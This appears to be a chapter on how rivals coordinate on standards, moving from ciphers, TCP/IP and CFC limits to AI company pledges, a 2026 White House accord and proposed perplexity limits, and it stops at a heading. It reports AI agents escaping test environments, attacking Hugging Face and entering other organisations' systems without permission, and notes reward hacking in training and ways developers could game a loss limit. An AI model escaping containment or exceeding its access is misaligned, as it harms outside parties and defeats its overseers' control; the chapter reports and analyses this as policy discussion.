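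### The Advanced Encryption Standard

Companies and governments use ciphers to scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the 1990s the American government's standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), was becoming obsolete. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Many cryptographers had never fully trusted DES, because the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, had helped design it and the designers had kept their reasoning secret.

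Experts disagreed about what should replace it. Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher of this kind is secure, so cryptographers trust a design mainly because skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Each team of designers tended to trust its own design most.

In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, opened a public competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It published the rules before seeing any entries. Each cipher had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and its owners had to let anyone in the world use it for free if it won. NIST would judge security first, then cost and speed, then how well the design suited different devices. Each team had to publish its whole design and explain its choices.

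Fifteen ciphers from 12 countries qualified in 1998 for NIST's competition to choose a new encryption standard, and NIST invited everyone to attack them. The designers had the skill and incentive to find flaws in rival entries. At the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found weaknesses in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, soon after hearing it presented. Self-interest did little to make the evidence less reliable, because others could check an attack without trusting the person who found it.

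NIST chose five finalists for the Advanced Encryption Standard in 1999. At the last conference, in April 2000, it polled the attendees. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 86 votes in favour and 10 against. IBM's MARS received 13 in favour and 84 against. The poll was not binding, but it gave the losing teams a good idea of what other attendees thought before NIST announced its decision. In October NIST chose Rijndael. It judged all five finalists secure enough, and thought Rijndael offered the best combination of security, speed and flexibility.

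The other teams did not have to agree that Rijndael was the most secure. Some experts still thought that Serpent, another finalist, had a larger safety margin. The teams had accepted the procedure before they knew who would win, and the losers lost little more than prestige, since the winner could not charge for its cipher. NIST had no entry of its own, and its choice of a Belgian design over three from American companies made it hard to accuse NIST of favouritism.

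A convener can lose this kind of trust. In 2006 NIST approved Dual EC DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that had not come through an open competition. Cryptographers soon pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants could have included a secret way to predict its output. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. AES survived the scandal, in part because outsiders had designed it and thousands of people had examined it.

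### Replacing ciphers before a quantum computer can break them

AES protects messages between people who already share a key. To agree on a key over the internet, computers have mostly relied on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Estimates of when anyone will build one vary widely, and some experts doubt it will happen soon. But an attacker can store messages now and decrypt them later, so waiting for agreement on the date would leave messages sent in the meantime exposed.

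In 2016 NIST started another public competition, for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 entries the following year and again invited anyone to attack them. Many of the attacks succeeded. In February 2022 the Belgian cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

An even more surprising break came that July, when SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, had just reached the fourth round. Researchers had studied the idea behind it for more than ten years. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary, non-quantum processor. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

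The process worked in the sense that NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard when it was broken. But SIKE's long survival had been weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because few people understood both the cipher and the relevant mathematics. The people trying to break it had a common gap in their knowledge, much as the ozone models all lacked the same reaction.

Engineers had prepared for this kind of surprise. When Google and Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, tested SIKE in 2019, they combined it with an established method. An attacker had to break both to read a message, so SIKE's failure alone exposed no messages. Such a hybrid suits people who disagree, because those who doubt that quantum computers are coming lose only a little speed, and those who distrust the new mathematics keep the old protection.

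In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on related mathematical problems, so in March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. It planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it received already used post-quantum key agreement. A few browser makers and network companies had switched it on, and most users probably never noticed. Signatures are taking longer because many more organisations have to replace certificates, software and equipment.

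### Why the internet runs on TCP/IP

Two computers can communicate only if they follow the same rules, called protocols. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP in 1974, with funding from the US Defense Department. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization began work on a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

OSI had far more official support, with backing from European governments, telephone companies and large computer manufacturers. The American government backed it too, and from 1990 required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new network equipment. But its committees included companies with conflicting interests and often settled disputes by adding another option to the standard, so two products could both follow OSI and still be unable to communicate.

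TCP/IP already worked, and the Defense Department had moved its own network to it on 1 January 1983. That year the University of California, Berkeley, included it in a version of the Unix operating system that many universities used. Anyone could read the specifications for free. Its engineers described their method as "rough consensus and running code", and they expected at least two independent versions of a protocol to work together before it could advance far towards becoming a standard. The network grew from a few hundred computers in 1983 to more than 300,000 in 1990 and over a million in 1992. In 1995 the American government dropped its requirement to buy OSI products.

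A small calculation shows why the early lead mattered. Suppose a buyer thinks OSI is the better design and values it at 3, against 2 for TCP/IP. Being able to reach other computers is worth up to 10 more, in proportion to the share that use the same protocols. If *s* is the share using TCP/IP, the buyer should choose it when

2 + 10*s* > 3 + 10(1 − *s*)

which is true when *s* is above 55%. Beyond that point, even people who prefer OSI choose TCP/IP, and each of them makes it more attractive to the next.

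The same effect can keep a standard in use after it needs replacing. TCP/IP's designers did not build in encryption, and engineers have been adding it ever since. The designers also allowed too few addresses. IPv6, a successor with far more addresses, has existed since the 1990s, but it cannot communicate directly with the old version and still carries only about half of the traffic to large websites. If AI developers settle early on a convenient but unsafe way of building systems, a safer one could also be slow to replace it.

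### When a standard needs enforcement

A company that abandoned TCP/IP would lose contact with its customers, so nobody has to punish it for leaving. The same is largely true of AES. A bank that invented its own cipher couldn't exchange messages with other banks, and would probably be less secure. In both cases, each user benefits from using the same standard as the others, and has less to gain by leaving as more people adopt it.

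As more companies obeyed the limits on CFCs, the chemicals became scarcer and cheating became more profitable. Smugglers brought large amounts into the United States in the 1990s. The substitutes cost more, and individual buyers gained nothing noticeable from a healthier ozone layer, so even good substitutes needed limits and trade bans to support them.

Whether developers would keep to a safer AI design therefore depends on what would happen to one that refused it after the others had accepted it. A common way for AI agents to identify themselves to websites could spread like TCP/IP, because an agent that didn't use it might be unable to book a flight or make a payment. Developers might also adopt a safety method that made their products more reliable, just as biologists used a weakened strain of bacteria partly because it let them work in simpler laboratories. A limit on capability is more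 like the limit on CFCs, because a developer that secretly exceeded it while most others obeyed it would have the best product on the market.

Governments could copy the Montreal approach and make access to customers, advanced chips or data centres depend on following the rules. That would work best if the countries that control most of the chips and the market joined first, since being excluded by a small group would not be enough to make others comply. Cutting off access to customers would be harder for AI than for refrigerators, which customs officers can inspect, because people can use an AI model in another country over the internet.

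Cheating on the CFC ban is also unusually easy to detect, because the gas ends up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were declaring almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Secretly training a forbidden AI model would not release a gas that inspectors could detect, so they would have to look for the developer's chips, its electricity use or someone willing to report it.

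## AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026: from shared warnings to a voluntary accord

Until 2023, people who feared a catastrophe from AI mostly discussed it among themselves. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

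In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The statement included no probability or specific action, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%. Each company now knew that its rivals' leaders had publicly expressed concern, and that its rivals knew the same about its own leaders, but none of the companies had promised to act.

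In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, let outside experts test their models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that each would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. A company that doubted the danger could therefore choose a threshold it never expected to reach, and nobody could fine a company that broke its promise.

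In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary review of frontier models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### A shared text that records disagreement

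In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They also supported a scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, published in February 2026.

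Independent experts write the report. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. They summarise evidence and do not recommend policies, so they avoid the arguments that governments would find hardest to settle.

The report also does not try to produce a single risk estimate. The first edition said experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of human control. It then described three views about the next several years: that a loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. People who doubt the risk and people who worry about it can both accept this description of the debate as accurate.

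This gives governments common knowledge of where experts disagree, and makes it harder for any government to present one expert's view as settled science. It does less to explain the disagreement than the joint ozone assessment of 1985 did, because it collects existing studies that used different methods.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People with very different politics signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

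They had reason to object to the condition for ending the ban. If lifting it requires a broad consensus, scientists who still see a serious danger have something close to a veto. A company that put the risk at 2% would have to wait until most of the field held a similar view, and the forecasting studies suggest that could take a very long time.

### Employees speak in public

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatories. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

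The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

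After July, no one at these companies could think only a few colleagues were worried. But the statement called for a way to slow AI development without specifying when to use it, so even someone who thought the risk was low could want it as a precaution.

The signatures were also a poor guide to what the companies would do. Meta's chief scientist for AI and its director of alignment and risk both signed, but two months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose views were a better guide to Meta's behaviour, came out against a coordinated slowdown.

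### The incidents as shared evidence

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, everyone had the same event to argue about. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack and published their findings, so rivals did not have to rely on OpenAI's account. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

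These reports are more credible than most warnings because they made the companies that published them look careless. They also made it harder to blame the problem on one badly run laboratory. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

People still disagreed about what the incidents meant. The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei thought this was because the agents were not yet very capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers. Yann LeCun, by contrast, blamed poor containment.

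Later events could help decide between these views. Curi, Mills and Fried report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack. According to a headline on the page of Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI announced in late September that its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. A second escape is harder to attribute to a single oversight, since OpenAI had good reason to tighten its security after the first, but it does not show that more capable agents would cause a catastrophe.

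### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and signs since the summer that AI was speeding up its own development. He feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build better ones still, could outrun people's ability to control the results.

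His plan has three steps, each of which requires more actors to cooperate:

1. **One company.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Companies in democratic countries.** The developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
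3. **All leading countries.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, placing evaluators inside the company, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step lets a company show its rivals that it is keeping a promise, which makes later promises about speed more credible, but it does not slow development on its own.

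For the third step, Amodei described a range of possible agreements with rival states. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require states to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make everyone much safer. He pointed out that Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

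Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He likened this to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on existing models could greatly reduce the danger. He had changed his mind about how much restraint would achieve, which could have led him to support a slowdown even if his risk estimate had stayed the same.

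### Who agreed and who objected

The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI had publicly agreed with Amodei within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He wrote that progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

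Four rivals had each said in public that AI should advance more slowly, and each could see that the others had said it. This was much closer to the loudspeaker in the common-knowledge experiments than anything before it. But none of them named a speed, a starting date or a test result that would trigger a slowdown, so even a company that expected its rivals to keep their word did not know what that would require them to do.

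Besides Zuckerberg, some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. In the earlier example with ten rivals, a worried developer would hold back only if it was nearly certain that each rival would too. Meta's open refusal therefore gave the other companies a reason to doubt that a purely voluntary slowdown would hold.

The American government was a larger obstacle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that would bankrupt them if strongly enforced.

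Even an official who was very worried about AI might race if sure that China would, so Bessent's argument does not depend on a low estimate of the risk. Answering it would require evidence about China's behaviour rather than more warnings about AI.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

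On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They filed the case in a federal court in California on behalf of other paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the leaders' public statements on 12 September amounted to an illegal deal to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They cite the July employee statement as evidence of earlier coordination.

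The case brings competition law into conflict with the theory of common knowledge, because the plaintiffs treat the exchange of public statements as the offence. They accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. The companies had made the least progress on these two routes, because none wanted to slow down alone and the government did not want to force them to.

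An exemption also has opponents outside the White House. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to stifle competition. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the competition experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety conversations are legal, but it would probably not protect an agreement to release better products more slowly, which a pacing deal would require.

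### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the industry's leaders and signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, using his preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control:

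1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
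4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, so Gan's racing model predicts that it will not slow the race.

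The accord is a good example of people agreeing on what to do without agreeing on the risk. Amodei wanted a slowdown, Zuckerberg did not, and Huang had dismissed Hinton's risk estimate as unscientific, but all three could sign the text. A company can want its models to stop breaking into other people's computers whatever its view on extinction.

The participants reached the accord by leaving out the subject they disagreed about. Every signature was voluntary, so the least worried participants, including the president, could keep out anything they thought too burdensome. In this respect, the accord resembles a treaty that needs unanimous consent. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)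 reports both reactions and sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Another weakness for coordination is that the auditors report to the company's own board. This may make that company safer, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what the auditors found, and none of the four layers provides that information. Amodei's embedded evaluators would report incidents as well as check promises, so they could do more to build trust between companies, depending on who received their reports.

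Internal controls also depend on managers heeding warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have heard those warnings, which is an argument for the fourth layer. But the committee would still have had to overrule the executives of a company that, on the day of the signing, was launching a new range of AI products that act more independently.

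Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation, and in the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic debated how to measure a common limit. The first step of Amodei's September plan had progressed fastest because it was the only one a company could take alone.

### Britain and China

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

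Hardly any government would say it wanted to lose control of AI, so the principle should be easy to sign. Whether it restrains anyone will depend on what counts as control. One state could claim that a person who can switch off a system controls it, while another might think control is already lost if nobody understands what the system is doing. Disclosing incidents is a more specific commitment, and other states could at least notice if a country failed to report a known incident. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so binding domestic rules would not back the compact at first.

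Chinese officials have also begun to speak more openly about losing control of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

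This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders see no danger. It is weaker evidence against Bessent's claim that China will not pause, because a government can fear a technology and still race to build it, as American companies have done. American officials can also discount China's warnings as self-serving, because China is behind in AI. Chinese officials have a similar reason to be suspicious when Amodei calls for cooperation while urging the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced technology.

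The two governments have taken one practical step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't require anyone to slow down, but if both sides use it honestly, they will learn about the same incidents at about the same time, and each will know what the other has been told.

### Could a few leaders simply agree?

In April, Grace (2026) doubted in *An easy coordination problem?* that coordination was as hard as people assumed. Grace, who also led the large survey of AI researchers, noted that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are all caught up in the race and all say that AI is a huge danger. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was on a world-champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four decided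 together that they wanted one. China's leader would have to agree too, but she saw no sign that anyone had seriously tried to persuade him.

One reply is that the conduct of AI companies' leaders shows they do not want to slow down. If they preferred that everyone slow down, and raced only because their rivals did, they should have been lobbying for rules to slow the whole industry, but there was little sign of this before 2026. A second reply is that these leaders have less power than they seem to. Investors and boards support them because their companies are advancing, and might replace a chief executive who stopped.

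Events in September supported Grace on one point. Once Amodei made a proposal, his main rivals endorsed it in about a day, so neither distrust nor the difficulty of arranging a conversation had made public agreement impossible. The companies also started asking for rules that would bind everyone, which, according to the first reply, they would do if they were sincere. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, warned that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. The companies' lobbying on specific bills would be better evidence of their sincerity than their essays.

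Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. These leaders seem to have failed to agree on a full pause because they did not want one, at least under the conditions they expected.

It is harder to tell whether the companies want the slower pace they endorsed. In the three-zone illustration, a developer in the middle zone sincerely prefers joint restraint but would still cheat on it, so racing today does not prove that a developer's leader is lying. Competition law and the president's opposition gave the companies real reasons not to make a deal. Each could still have published the exact slowdown it would accept if a law required the same of everyone, but by the end of September none had done so.

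Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, partly because job candidates who choose Anthropic for those practices tell its rivals why. He says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and admits that leading also speeds up the field. A company that believes everyone is safer when it is ahead will be reluctant to accept any slowdown that might let a rival overtake it. If several companies believe this about themselves, they can all support restraint in general and still reject most specific proposals for it.

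### Do calls for restraint serve the leading companies?

A slowdown could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

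Trump assumed the opposite, that strict rules would ruin the companies asking for them. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, which fits his view better than Karpf's. Investors would have had less reason to sell if they had expected an arrangement that protected the leading companies' profits. However, a slowdown could hurt the industry and still leave the leading company better placed against its rivals.

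The companies' positions only partly fit the charge. Meta opposed the slowdown, which would have made it harder for Meta to catch up. But OpenAI supported the slowdown even though, by Karpf's account, it was losing to Anthropic. Altman also delayed OpenAI's share offering, saying the company first had to be able to make confident decisions about safety. In the meantime, though, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

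A slowdown might still be a good idea even if the leading companies would profit from it. DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits protected the ozone layer. The companies' interest matters more for the details, such as how heavily the rules burden small competitors and where any limit falls. Governments could reduce the danger of self-serving rules by applying the strictest ones only to the most capable systems and having people with no stake in any of the companies choose the limit.

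## The search for a common limit and a safer design for AI

None of the AI company leaders who called for slower progress in September 2026 said how to measure progress. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly debating a specific measure. Others had proposed limits on computing power, and some researchers wanted developers to adopt a safer kind of AI.

Five questions help to show whether developers who disagree about the danger could settle on any of these:

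1. Is it simple enough to stand out?
2. Would rivals get the same answer if they measured it?
3. Does it track the danger?
4. How easily could a developer cheat?
5. Would people with low and high risk estimates both accept it?

### What perplexity measures

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining alone.

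Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss. Testers show the model a text and note the probability it gave to each token that came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A lower average is better.

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. The perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

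### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He asks developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning.

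This is a conditional commitment, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He published OpenAI's scores, which gave its competitors a clearer idea of its progress. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the range in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
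| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

A perplexity of 2 falls inside Pachocki's range and would make an obvious focal point. However, a model's perplexity depends on the text used to test it. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tested 13 models on part of its own code, which rivals don't have. A common limit would need a shared text that no developer had trained on. A neutral body could keep the text secret and run the tests, much as NIST ran the encryption competitions.

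Cotra and Denain, of METR, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one, which is very little time to negotiate a limit. The acceleration may not be entirely real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and that OpenAI admits it used little test data. The post's own view is that the acceleration is probably real.

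Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post names no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

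That fairly describes what the post requires. But publishing the scores took OpenAI further than the September statements had, because it gave up a commercial secret and pressured rivals to do the same.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's pretraining loss curve. The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and scores well above Anthropic's best released model on the company's index of general ability.

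Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns in RL. He compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's index. The capability scores below are from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses are from 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), an article on Sina Finance.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
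|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

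A limit on pretraining could also make AI more dangerous. Developers would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In RL, a model may find a way to earn rewards without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of RL training environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also invent better training methods while the limit was in place. They might then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

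Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily cheat by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a developer could make its model give 2% of its probability to random tokens during the test. This would raise the log-perplexity by about 0.02, enough to move a model from 0.69 to 0.71 and avoid a limit that applies below 0.70. The developer could then undo the change. Outside evaluators working inside the company might catch this crude trick, but they would have more trouble detecting subtle changes to the training data.

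Even honest developers can get different scores because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, for example, would give both models the same score.

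Kaplan also suggests tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the danger, but a limit based on four measures would be harder to agree on and explain than one number. Each company would also have to trust a measure its rival had built, since the capability index is Anthropic's and the test text is OpenAI's.

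Whether sceptics and worriers could both accept a perplexity limit depends on the milestone for lifting it. A sceptic might agree to stop at 0.70 if the milestone looked a few months away. But in a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If that is right, a worrier who insisted on such evidence would be asking the sceptic for a very long halt. Still, Anthropic said it had discussed the pace of frontier development with OpenAI, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

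### Limits on training compute

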